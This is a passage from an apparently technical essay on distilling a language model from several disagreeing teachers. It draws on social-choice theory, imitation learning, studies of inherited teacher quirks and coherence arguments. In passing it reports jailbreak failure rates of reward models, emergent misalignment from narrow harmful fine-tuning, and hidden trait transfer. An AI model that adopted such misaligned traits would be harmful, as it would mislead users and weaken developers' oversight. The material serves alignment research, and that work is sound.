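The combined model kept most of the skill at judging helpfulness, but it failed on jailbreaks far more often than the harmlessness model. Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models that output a distribution of scores for each response. They used the low end of that distribution to pick responses, which penalizes those that the two criteria disagree about. In the better version, this cut jailbreak failures to 13.4%, with 66.2% agreement on helpfulness.

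These results apply to a student that scores each response and to a chatbot trained to maximize those scores, but not to a student that directly matches its teachers' choice probabilities. The voting rule can also be changed. For example, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites work by Hollender and Kraiczy that reweights the Bradley–Terry loss so that the scores follow the majority whenever the majority's choices fit a ranking. No such change can make the scores follow the majority when its choices form a cycle, because no ranking fits a cycle.

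A student's choices are hard to trace back to its teachers' preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a proof by Qin and colleagues that choices between pairs are not enough to identify the mix of preferences behind them. For instance, an even mix of the rankings X-Y-Z and Z-Y-X gives 50% on every pair, and so does an even mix of X-Z-Y and Y-Z-X. Identifying the mix requires rankings of three or more options. By assuming a particular form for the noise, Chawla and colleagues could faithfully recover mixtures of up to four rankings, but recovery got worse with five.

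### Harsanyi's theorem

Economists also arrived at the weighted sum of utilities, by a different argument. In 1955 John Harsanyi asked what a group's preferences must look like if the group is rational and respects its members' unanimous judgments. Pivato sets out the premises in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. Each member and the group rank lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, by expected utility, each using their own utility function. If all members are indifferent between two lotteries, the group is too.

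These premises imply that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. Some weights could still be negative, unless the group must also rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever every member does. If the group must also strictly prefer a lottery that one member strictly prefers and no member opposes, every weight is positive.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain the result in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* with a group that divides fruit between Ann and Bob, who both like coconuts least. In the first gamble, a coin toss decides whether Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry, or both get coconuts. In the second, it decides whether Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut, or Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry. In both gambles, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or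 a coconut. Each is therefore indifferent between the gambles, so the group has to be too.

Let the group's utility for two coconuts be zero. The first gamble is then worth half the group's utility for the apple and strawberry together. The second is worth half the sum of its utilities for the apple alone and the strawberry alone. Since the gambles are equally good, the utility of the two fruits together equals the sum of their separate utilities. When only Ann's fruit varies, the group must rank lotteries as Ann does, so its utility for her fruit is proportional to hers.

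Harsanyi's theorem shows that if a student maximizes expected utility and never overrides its teachers when they agree, then it maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. The theorem does not show that distillation produces such a student, or specify what the weights should be. The arithmetic target in the running example does not meet the theorem's premises, because its preferences form a cycle and no utility function can represent them. The geometric target with fixed weights has the form the theorem requires, as long as the utilities behind the teachers' choices also describe how they trade off risks.

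### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities. Teachers may also disagree about what is likely to happen, and then the theorem no longer holds. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered groups that combine their members' beliefs and values separately, then maximize expected utility. They also required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share, and never to choose an option when another would be better for some members and worse for none. They proved that a group can meet all these conditions only by taking its beliefs from one member, a dictator.

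*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) describes a related theorem. If members differ enough in both beliefs and values, a group that maximizes expected utility and follows every unanimous strict preference must take either its beliefs or its values from a single member. Under a stronger unanimity condition, no such group is possible.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who can fight a duel or call it off. Each has a utility of 1 for winning, 0 for no duel and −5 for losing, which is fatal. Each is 85% sure that he will win, so his expected utility from fighting is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10, and he prefers it to no duel. They agree to fight only because they disagree about both who would win and who they want to win.

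If a composite averages the two men's utilities, either man's victory has a utility of (1 − 5)/2 = −2, so the composite should call off the duel whatever it believes about who would win. This holds for any weight on the first man between 1/6 and 5/6, so the composite can respect the unanimous wish to fight only by giving one of them little weight.

Suppose the two gentlemen are teachers and a student learns from their answers. Both recommend the duel, so any pool of their recommendations does too. With equal weights, the geometric pool's average utilities are 0.10 for the duel, 0 for no duel and −2 for a certain victory by either man. This ranking has no cycle, as the proof guarantees. Yet the student recommends a duel over no duel while ranking both ways the duel can end below no duel. A student's ranking of actions can therefore be consistent and still conflict with its ranking of their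 consequences, and a test for cycles alone would not detect the conflict.

Mongin calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity and argues that it gives the group no reason to adopt the members' shared preference. Gilboa and colleagues require the group to follow its members' unanimous preferences only when the members also agree on the relevant probabilities. They prove that the group can then be rational, with utilities and beliefs that are both weighted sums of the members' own. Ordinary distillation pools the teachers' recommendations, so a laboratory using this remedy would instead have to extract each teacher's beliefs and values separately, pool them, and compute a recommendation from the result.

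Even with this remedy, a group's choice can depend on whether it averages its members' beliefs before or after they update on new information. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) changes the duel so that the second man doesn't mind dying and may have a better weapon. Both men then learn that his weapon is not better. If the group averages their beliefs first and updates the average, its probability that the first man wins is 0.83 and fighting has an expected utility of 0.08, so the group fights. If each man updates first and the group averages afterwards, the probability is 0.72 and the expected utility is −0.19, so the group doesn't fight.

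Dietrich proves that, under mild conditions, the only rules that keep a group rational both before and after it learns something are those that average utilities arithmetically and beliefs geometrically. This matters for language models because prompts constantly supply new information. A student trained on the arithmetic average of its teachers' beliefs would give inconsistent answers before and after receiving new information, even if each teacher updated perfectly.

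### Weights that follow the evidence

Members with different beliefs can sometimes do better than any fixed compromise. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each has a utility of 30 for the whole cake, 20 for half and 0 for none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green.

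A robot that gives Alice the whole cake if it sees red and Bob the whole cake if it sees green has an expected utility of 27 for each of them, by their own beliefs. Splitting the cake gives each only 20. No robot that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can do this well for both. Whatever color it sees, such a robot gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below 1/3, splits the cake if her weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above 2/3.

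Critch's theorem describes every policy that is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for both players. Such a policy evaluates each player's utility using that player's own beliefs, and multiplies each player's weight by the probability that player had given to the robot's observations. For example, if the weights start equal and Alice thought red was nine times as likely as the other player did, seeing red shifts the weights to 9:1 in her favor. If the players have the same beliefs, their relative weights never change, and the policy maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

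The robot favors Alice in some rooms and Bob in others, which might look incoherent to an outside observer, but Critch shows that its policy is also optimal for a single agent with the strange belief that one hidden coin toss settled both how the world works and whose utility is the right one to maximize. So when a student's preferences vary with its input, it is worth checking whether they follow the teacher whose predictions have turned out better.

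There is little reason to expect distillation to produce this pattern by itself. If Alice and Bob were teachers, each would always choose to keep the whole cake. The arithmetic pool of their choices gives the cake to one of them at random, so each has an expected utility of 15. The geometric pool with equal weights favors splitting the cake, which gives each 20. Neither pool takes the cake's color into account. The arithmetic pool over whole responses does shift its weights as a response grows, but the shift is based on the composite's own text, while Critch's weights depend only on observations. Pareto optimality is also a weak standard, since a robot that always served Alice alone would meet it.

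### Consistent judges and inconsistent verdicts

Beliefs have their own version of the Condorcet cycle. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss a court in which a defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. Three judges reason correctly from different premises:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
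| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit prove that no procedure, including majority voting, can handle every combination of individually consistent judges, treat all judges alike and all propositions alike, and always produce a complete and consistent set of verdicts.

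Courts can avoid inconsistent verdicts by voting only on the premises and deducing the rest, or by letting one person decide. They can also require a larger majority, and with three propositions, more than two thirds of the votes is enough to guarantee consistency. But three judges would then have to be unanimous, and in this case the court would reach no verdict on anything.

The theorem concerns yes-or-no judgments, and averaging probabilities instead can avoid the contradiction. Suppose each judge assigns a probability of 0.9 to a premise they accept and 0.1 to one they reject, and treats the two premises as independent. The judges' probabilities of liability are then 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81. The arithmetic pool assigns 0.63 to each premise and 0.33 to liability, which is consistent because two events with probability 0.63 can occur together 33% of the time. The contradiction appears only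 if the student rounds these probabilities to yes, yes and no.

The geometric pool, applied separately to each question, gives each premise 0.675 and liability 0.26. Two events with probability 0.675 must occur together at least 35% of the time, so these numbers are inconsistent even without rounding. The arithmetic pool keeps these beliefs consistent but can turn coherent preferences into a cycle, while the geometric pool with fixed weights prevents cycles but can make beliefs inconsistent. A laboratory that uses one pool for every kind of question must accept one of these problems, unless its teachers mostly agree.

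The paradox also suggests an experiment: ask the student whether the defendant is liable, first directly and then with step-by-step reasoning. A student that matched either pool would answer no to the direct question. When reasoning step by step, it would probably write that the contract was valid and that the defendant breached it. All three judges accept the rule that connects these premises to liability, so a student that had learned the rule from them would then find the defendant liable.

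## Does one network blend its teachers or learn when to act like each?

A lab that wants a student to imitate teachers A and B equally could have A write half the training responses and B the other half. It could also have both teachers score every token and train the student to match their average scores. Either way, the student's words will resemble A's about half the time overall. But only the student trained on whole responses does better by recognizing which teacher wrote the text so far and continuing as that teacher would.

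### When one teacher writes each response

Training on text lowers the student's cross-entropy. The lowest possible value belongs to a student that gives every token the probability it has in the training data after the same earlier text. Let w_i be the share of responses that teacher i wrote, and p_i(x_t | x_<t) the probability that teacher i gives to token x_t after the earlier tokens x_<t. By Bayes' rule, the probability that teacher i wrote the text so far is

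π_i(x_<t) = w_i Π_{s<t} p_i(x_s | x_<s) / Σ_j w_j Π_{s<t} p_j(x_s | x_<s)

and the ideal student's prediction is

q(x_t | x_<t) = Σ_i π_i(x_<t) p_i(x_t | x_<t)

This is an arithmetic pool whose weights change with the text. Each teacher's weight starts at w_i, or at that teacher's share of responses to that kind of prompt if the teachers answered different prompts.

Suppose A and B are equally common and each step has two possible words, one typical of A and one typical of B. Each teacher uses its own typical word with probability 0.9 and the other's with probability 0.1. After one word typical of A, A's weight is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. After two, it is 0.405 / (0.405 + 0.005) = 0.988.

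| Words so far, all typical of A | Weight on A | Next word typical of A, if one teacher wrote each response | Next word typical of A, if the target averages both teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.89 | 0.50 |

A student trained on whole responses writes ten words in a row typical of teacher A about 17% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a student trained on the teachers' average. Both use A's words half of the time overall, so an experimenter who measured only that overall rate would see no difference between them.

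The weights move more slowly when the teachers are more alike. While a response follows A, the log odds in A's favor grow on average by D_KL(p_A ‖ p_B) per token. If each teacher used its own typical word only 55% of the time, going from even odds to 9:1 would take about 110 words rather than one or two.

This matters for teachers A, B and C, which rank three options X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y. Suppose they always follow their rankings, and each training conversation contains answers from only one of them. If an ideal student chooses X over Y, it must then answer like A or C, since only B prefers Y. If it next chooses Y over Z, only A remains, so it chooses X over Z. If it chooses Z over Y instead, only C remains, so it chooses Z over X. Its answers within one conversation therefore never form a cycle. But if a test asks each question in a new conversation, the student's sampled answers form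 a cycle a third of the time.

If all the teachers answered the same kinds of prompts, the student follows one of them at random in each new conversation, so its behavior isn't repeatable. If teacher A answered the medical prompts and teacher B the legal ones, which teacher the student follows depends on the topic, as it does under routing. The student also stays with one teacher only for as long as the training data did. If the laboratory picked a new teacher at random for every reply, earlier replies would not help predict which teacher wrote the next one, and the student could switch teachers between replies.

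When every token has a pooled target, each teacher's weight stays fixed from token to token, so the teachers can mix within a sentence. Real teachers may mix less abruptly than the two in the example, because language models adapt to the text they continue. If a text opens in A's manner, B might continue in that manner for a while.

### When a student treats its own words as evidence

In the training data, a teacher wrote the earlier tokens, so they were good evidence about that teacher and any information the teacher had. When the student writes, it samples the earlier tokens itself, but the formula still treats them as the same evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls the resulting errors self-delusions.

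In their simplest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it, and a model learns to predict what the expert does and finds. When the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks at random. It then predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize, because every box the expert opened in the training data did.

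Ortega and colleagues also simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator without this knowledge starts by giving each arm a 20% chance of being the best. If it pulls an arm and wins nothing, the chance that this arm is the best should fall to 8%. But if the imitator counts its own pull as evidence, the chance rises to 33%, because an expert would probably have pulled the best arm.

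An imitator of this kind settled on a wrong arm in two of three 20-round runs, and pulled it 19 times in one of those two. Another imitator, which learned only from the payouts, was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs.

A student's own words are sometimes valid evidence, though. Ortega and colleagues point out that inferring the hidden variable from the action would be right if the action came first and determined the variable. A student's manner and preferences seem closer to this case, because once it has written two sentences as A, nothing outside the conversation makes it wrong to continue as A.

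Facts about the world are different. Suppose a medical teacher could read patients' lab results and recommended antibiotics only for bacterial infections. A student trained on its responses without the lab results would have to guess when to recommend them. When it did, it would then describe the infection as bacterial as confidently as the teacher, without having seen the evidence. If two teachers disagreed because they had read different documents, a student could be consistent within each conversation and still have no basis for what it says.

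*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem in driving. Human drivers who have seen a forecast of ice slow down, so a car that imitates them without the forecast may treat its own high speed as evidence that the road is clear. Vuorio and colleagues expect little harm when the environment soon reveals the hidden fact, and much more when the expert's actions reveal it better than the environment does. A chatbot's user may never say whether the infection was bacterial, so the problem can easily do harm in conversation.

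Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to let the imitator act and have the expert, who knows the hidden fact, show what it would have done at each step. The imitator's loss then depends on the probability it gave to the expert's action, regardless of which action it took. On-policy distillation has the same structure, because the student writes and a teacher scores each token.

But on-policy distillation also removes the reason to settle on one teacher. Suppose the laboratory picks A or B at random to score each conversation and doesn't tell the student which. The student's own words contain no information about that choice, so the ideal weight on each teacher stays at one half, even when the text resembles A's. The target for each token is the arithmetic or the geometric pool, depending on the direction of the loss. Only the prompt and the user's replies could shift the weights, and only if they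 were related to the choice of teacher. Switching from teacher-written text to on-policy distillation may therefore make a student less prone to treat its guesses as facts but more prone to mix its teachers.

### Giving the student a switch

Robotics researchers met the problem of mixed teachers earlier, because human demonstrators often do the same task in different ways. *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) extended generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL trains a policy, which chooses actions, against a second network trained to distinguish those actions from a human's. *InfoGAIL* gave the policy an extra input, a code drawn at random at the start of each run. It also rewarded the policy for behavior from which a third network could recover the code, so that the policy's actions would depend on the code.

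In a driving simulator, people overtook another car on the left in some demonstrations and on the right in others. Nobody labeled the sides, but the network learned to use one value of the code for left and the other for right. When Li and colleagues used the trained network to classify moments of human driving by side, it was correct 81.9% of the time, compared with 55.4% for a standard clustering method and 50% for chance.

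Plain GAIL blended the two maneuvers. Its car passed on the right, then swung suddenly to the left once it was ahead. Li and colleagues attribute this to the second network, which scored each situation and action separately rather than the whole drive. Each moment therefore looked human enough, even though no human had driven that way. A pooled target for every token creates a similar risk, since each token can be plausible for one of the teachers even if the whole response is plausible for none of them.

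A newer method for ensembles also keeps the members separable inside one network. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, argue that a single student trained on the average prediction is a poor way to preserve the members' uncertainty. Their student instead represents a whole family of functions. In the simplest version, its output for input x is

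f(x) = μ(x) + Φ(x)ᵀz

where the network computes an average prediction μ(x) and a list of directions Φ(x) in which the teachers tend to differ. The vector z consists of random numbers. Drawing z once and keeping it for every input gives one complete function that resembles a possible member of the ensemble, and drawing it again gives another. Park and colleagues report that this preserved uncertainty better than earlier methods did.

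A student with such an input could follow one teacher in every conversation if its developers fixed the input once. An ordinary distilled language model has no separate input for this, so the prompt and the text so far have to determine which teacher it follows. To test whether it switches between teachers, an experimenter could begin the student's answer with a few words in A's style in one trial and in B's style in another, then ask about something on which A and B have different preferences. If the student's preferences change to match the style, it has learned to act like each teacher. If they stay the same, it has probably blended the teachers or settled on one.

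### What an imperfect student learns

No real student reaches the ideal in the formula, and how close it gets depends partly on how much recognizing its teachers lowers its training loss. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a student that never recognizes which teacher it is continuing has a loss of 0.693 per word, compared with 0.325 for one that always does. With probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the difference between the two losses is only 0.005.

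A disagreement about values may affect only a few tokens, so it might contribute little to the loss. Style affects nearly every sentence, so a student may first learn to recognize its teachers by their style and only later, if at all, learn which preferences go with which style. A student with little spare capacity might instead learn one compromise between their preferences that it can use everywhere. This would be one route to value systematization, the proposed merging of many specific goals into fewer general ones.

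A student as accurate as its teacher often still gives different outputs. Stanton and colleagues showed this in 2021, according to Abbasi (2026) in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*. A good benchmark score therefore does not show that a student has copied its teachers' preferences, or even their probabilities.

Allen-Zhu and Li offer a theory of why one student can still learn much of what several networks have learned. They assume that the data are "multi-view", meaning that most images contain several features, each sufficient to identify the object. A car might be recognizable by its wheels or by its headlights. A network trained on labels can learn just one of these features, depending on its random initialization, and memorize the few training images that lack it. Little training signal then remains for learning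 the other feature, so the network fails on new images that show only that one.

They prove this for a small network and artificial data in which a fraction of images, roughly μ, shows only one feature. A single network misclassifies about μ/2 of new images, because it has learned the wrong feature for about half of those single-feature images. An average over enough networks has an error of at most 0.01μ, and so does one student distilled from them. The averaged soft targets depend on which features an image contains, so the student has to learn both features to match them. Even distillation from a single network reduces the error to at most 0.26μ. The student learns the feature favored by its own random starting point as well as the teacher's, and about half the time these differ, so it ends up with both.

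The theory also predicts that distilled students resemble one another more than ordinary networks do, so averaging them should help less. In the experiments on 100 classes of images, averaging ten ordinary networks raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points. Averaging ten distilled students raised it by only 2.0 points, from 73.6% to 75.6%.

Wheels and headlights are both evidence of a car, so a student can learn both without conflict. But if teacher A favors blunt answers and teacher B favors gentle ones, a student can learn every feature that either teacher responds to and still have to favor one style over the other. The multi-view theory explains how one network can learn the features that several teachers use, but it doesn't predict which teacher's preferences the student will follow.

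### What students inherit from a particular teacher

Two studies from 2026 compared students of different teachers example by example. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) studied models that classify whether a jet, a spray of particles from a collision, came from a top quark or is a more common background jet. They distilled each of six teachers into each of five student designs, and compared every student with one of the same design trained only on the true labels.

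In all 30 pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the student trained without a teacher did. When two teachers disagreed about a background jet, a student was more likely to mistake it for a top-quark jet if its own teacher had done so. Two quite different student designs also made similar average predictions when they had the same teacher.

Distillation removed far more mistakes than it passed on. One student design, a small transformer taught by the strongest teacher, repeated 235 of that teacher's false alarms, compared with 211 without distillation. Among the background jets that the teacher classified correctly, distillation reduced the student's false alarms from 303 to 100.

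Size also limited how well a student could learn from its teacher. Distillation brought a transformer with about 16,000 parameters much closer to its teacher's predictions, but it brought one with about 1,200 no closer. The limit depends on the student's design, since a student of another type with about 1,800 parameters still gained a little from distillation.

Abbasi's own experiments used a year of encrypted internet traffic. The students identified which of 102 web services each connection belonged to, and their outputs also gave a score for how unfamiliar the connection looked. Abbasi distilled students from two teachers of nearly equal accuracy and tested whether each student's ranking of connections by this score was closer to its own teacher's ranking than to the other teacher's. To remove resemblance not caused by distillation, Abbasi measured the same difference in closeness for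 a student trained without a teacher and subtracted it.

| Teachers compared | Shift in correlation towards the student's own teacher |
|---|---|
| A group of five networks and one wider network | +0.007 and +0.026 |
| Two networks that differ only in random seed | +0.022 and +0.019 |
| A transformer and the group of five | +0.043 (student of the transformer) |
| The group of five and the wider network, with only the teacher's top labels copied | 0.000 (student of the group) |

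These shifts are small. Students trained without any teacher also resembled some members of the group more than others, typically by about 0.006 and in 5% of cases by more than 0.016. The shift of 0.007 is so close to this ordinary variation that it is hard to distinguish from it, but the other positive shifts are larger than nearly all of the variation.

All the positive shifts came from training at a temperature of 4. At a temperature of 1, which gave the best accuracy, students of the first two teachers showed no measurable shift. The teachers assigned almost all their probability to the top label, so their outputs contained little else for a student to learn. How much a student resembles a particular teacher may therefore depend on a training setting that a developer chose only for accuracy.

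Abbasi also made some teachers overconfident by planting a misleading clue in their training data. Their students became more overconfident too, although the students never saw the clue. This is similar to, but milder than, hidden trait transfer, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that seem unrelated to it.

The two studies show that a student can inherit habits from one teacher that another equally good teacher lacks. They provide much less evidence about agents. Most of the students had only one teacher, and Abbasi distilled a group of five but did not analyse whether the student switched between its members. Every question had a right answer, and each input was separate, so a student's earlier outputs could not push it towards one teacher. A language model distilled from several teachers could inherit quirks from all of them whether it blends the teachers or switches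 between them.

### Does acting like a teacher change what the student represents as true?

A student that follows teacher A in one conversation and teacher B in another might have two conflicting sets of beliefs about the world, or one set of beliefs and two ways of speaking. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied a related question with models that played historical figures and typical people of past eras. Charles Darwin, for example, would probably have accepted the false claim that light travels through a substance called the aether.

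They used a truth probe, a simple classifier that scores a statement as true or false from the model's internal activity. On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true statement scores 1. They also wrote false claims into the model's replies, told it that many experts disagreed, and recorded how often it stood by the claims. In a separate test, they asked it questions whose answers depended on the false claim.

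For Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, the results were:

| Training | Rise in truth score of false claims | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Fine-tuning made the model identify as the character 98% of the time but hardly changed how it represented the character's false beliefs. When challenged on those beliefs, it often withdrew the claim but stayed in character. Prompting alone also produced convincing characters with little internal change.

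Character training is a kind of distillation. Another model writes responses that follow a description of the character, and the student learns to prefer them to its own. The student then trains on descriptions of itself in character. This training moved the truth scores further and made the model much more likely to defend the claims. In emergent misalignment, training on narrow bad behavior, such as giving harmful medical advice, makes a model misbehave broadly. This had the largest effect on truth scores, but the figures come from a different set of false claims, including denials of historical atrocities, so the comparison is not exact.

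A distilled student could therefore contradict itself across conversations without representing the contradictory claims as true, at least if its training resembled the fine-tuning more than the character training. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that the probe may respond to plausibility rather than truth. Still, its scores were somewhat related to behavior. The fine-tuned models stood by about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those that scored one above.

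Each of these models learned one character at a time, and the probe concerned facts rather than preferences, but the challenge could be adapted to a student with several teachers. An experimenter would let the student take A's side in one conversation and B's in another, then push back in both. If the student retreated to the same position each time, it would look more like it had one set of preferences and two ways of speaking. If it defended A's view in one conversation and B's in the other, and based its later choices in each on the view it had defended, the conflict would affect more than how it speaks.

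## Does anything push the student towards a single set of goals?

A student that sides with teacher A in one conversation and teacher B in another might not stay that way. According to a well-known argument, an agent with inconsistent preferences will waste things it values, so capable agents should end up with one consistent set of goals. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, breaks the argument into two premises. The first is that an agent that does not maximize expected utility is liable to pick a strategy even though another is better for it in some respect and worse in none. The second is that sufficiently advanced agents will not do that. Together, the premises imply that sufficiently advanced agents will maximize expected utility.

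If this is right, a divided student will eventually become a unified one. The main argument for the first premise uses money pumps, which are series of trades that leave an agent poorer with nothing in return.

### What a money pump shows

The simplest pump works on the chooser that always picks tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa and cocoa over tea. A seller keeps offering swaps until the chooser has paid to get back the drink it started with. But a chooser that looks ahead can avoid this. Suppose it has tea and knows the seller will offer cocoa for the tea, then coffee for the cocoa, then tea for the coffee plus a cent. It foresees that if it takes the coffee, it will end up with tea and one cent less, which it likes less than cocoa. So it accepts the cocoa, refuses the coffee and pays nothing.

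Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives a version that works on choosers that plan ahead. The chooser again has tea and knows every offer in advance, and accepting any offer ends the deal. The seller first asks for a cent to go away. If the chooser refuses, the seller offers coffee for the tea, and if it refuses again, cocoa for the tea. The chooser would accept the cocoa, because it prefers cocoa to tea. Refusing the coffee would therefore leave it with cocoa, and it prefers coffee to cocoa, so it would accept the coffee. Refusing to pay the cent would therefore leave it with coffee. The chooser prefers tea minus a cent to coffee, so it pays the cent and keeps the tea it started with.

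This argument needs several premises:

- The chooser prefers tea to coffee by some margin, so that a small enough price does not reverse the preference.
- It plans backwards from what it would choose later, and trusts itself to follow its preferences then.
- Each choice depends only on the options still available, not on earlier refusals. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
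- Preferences are irrational if they would force such a payment in even one possible situation, however unlikely.

The last premise limits what we can conclude about AI from the argument. Gustafsson says the argument is not meant to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. It is about rationality, and a network can be irrational for years without losing anything if nobody offers it a series of trades that exploits its preferences.

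The theorem people usually cite, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that an agent maximizes expected utility if and only if its preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms, including completeness and transitivity. Thornley adds that the theorem does not mention losses. Money pump arguments have to link the axioms to losses, and they rely on further premises that might be false. Thornley mainly disputes the money pump argument for completeness.

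### Having no preference

An agent can fail to prefer either of two options without being indifferent between them. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to either pot will make you prefer it. But in Thornley's example, someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might still be unable to choose if the egg came with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules out such gaps.

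Gaps in preferences also seem to make an agent exploitable. The owner of the egg might swap it for the album, then swap the album and a dollar for the egg. Neither swap goes against the owner's preferences, but the owner doesn't have to make either one.

Gustafsson describes a longer series of offers that does compel a cautious owner. The owner of the egg can first pay one dollar to end the deal. If they refuse, they can pay two dollars to end it. If they refuse that too, they can swap the egg for the album, and if they refuse again, they can swap it for the album minus a dollar. An owner who refuses every offer keeps the egg and pays nothing.

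The owner can reason backwards from the last offer, where they might choose either the egg or the album minus a dollar. Accepting the album when it is free is therefore safer, since refusing could lead to the album minus a dollar and could not lead to anything the owner likes more than the album. When leaving costs two dollars, the owner is torn between paying and going on to get the album. So when leaving costs one dollar, a cautious owner pays to keep the egg, even though it was never at risk, because refusing could end in paying two.

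Thornley avoids this problem with a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. An owner who follows this policy and refuses to pay one dollar will not later pay two, and an owner who refuses the album will not later accept the album minus a dollar. The owner therefore ends up with the egg or the album without paying anything, and has no remaining reason to be cautious. Thornley proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it can plan backwards.

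The policy violates decision-tree separability because it lets earlier refusals affect later choices. Gustafsson regards those refusals as sunk costs. That may be correct as a theory of rationality, but an engineer could still build an agent that remembers what it refused, and there is no obvious reason training couldn't produce one.

Cycles in an agent's preferences are harder to defend than gaps. An agent with gaps can avoid losses by breaking ties sensibly, but an agent with cycles has to overrule its own preferences. To keep its tea for free, the cyclic chooser would have to turn down cocoa at the end even though it prefers cocoa to tea. Disagreeing teachers can produce both problems in the student.

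### A committee with vetoes

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) shows how disagreement produces gaps in a group's preferences. A committee changes its pizza only if every member agrees. One member prefers any pizza with pepperoni to any pizza without it, and another feels the same way about mushrooms. The committee will swap plain cheese for either topping, and either topping for a pizza with both, but it won't swap pepperoni for mushrooms or mushrooms for pepperoni.

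The committee would refuse to switch between pepperoni and mushrooms even for free, so it is not indifferent between them. A seller still can't money-pump it, because it only accepts swaps that leave every member at least as well off, and no series of such swaps can return it to its original pizza with less money.

Wentworth also argues that a committee of this kind can reproduce any preferences over a finite number of options, as long as they contain no cycles. So if a student behaved like several members with vetoes, that would not show it had learned from several teachers.

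The same model covers preferences that depend on history. In one of Wentworth's examples, a traveler prefers New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. Treating "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia" as different options removes the apparent contradiction. For a language model, the history is the conversation so far. A student whose preferences varied with the conversation could therefore be hard to exploit, as long as its preferences over whole histories had no cycles.

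### Why the committee might unite

Four years later, Wentworth had changed position. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that members with vetoes do better by giving some of them up, and that this turns the committee into a single utility maximizer. In their example, John and David share a pizza and have these utilities:

| Pizza | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
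| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David receive a few random offers to swap their pizza for another, and either of them can veto a swap. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one of them vetoes any swap to or from anchovy, so as a pair they have no preference between anchovy and either of the other two. We cannot treat these missing preferences as ties, because anchovy would then be exactly as good as both mushroom and pepperoni, even though the pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom.

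The vetoes leave both of them worse off. Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and are offered only anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and are offered only pepperoni. They refuse both offers, for an average utility of 2 for David and 1.5 for John. If John gave up his veto on anchovy in exchange for David giving up his on pepperoni, they would end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half, raising their averages to 2.5 and 2. Their shared ranking would then be complete, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

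This contract can be unfair if one of the offers is more common. If the mushroom case comes up 20% of the time and the anchovy case 80%, the same exchange lowers David's average from 2.6 to 2.2. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by drawing lots when the contract is signed. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with a probability of one quarter. The chance of ending up with anchovy stays at 80%, and the 20% chance of mushroom becomes a 20% chance of pepperoni. David's average rises to 2.8, and John's rises from 1.2 to 1.4.

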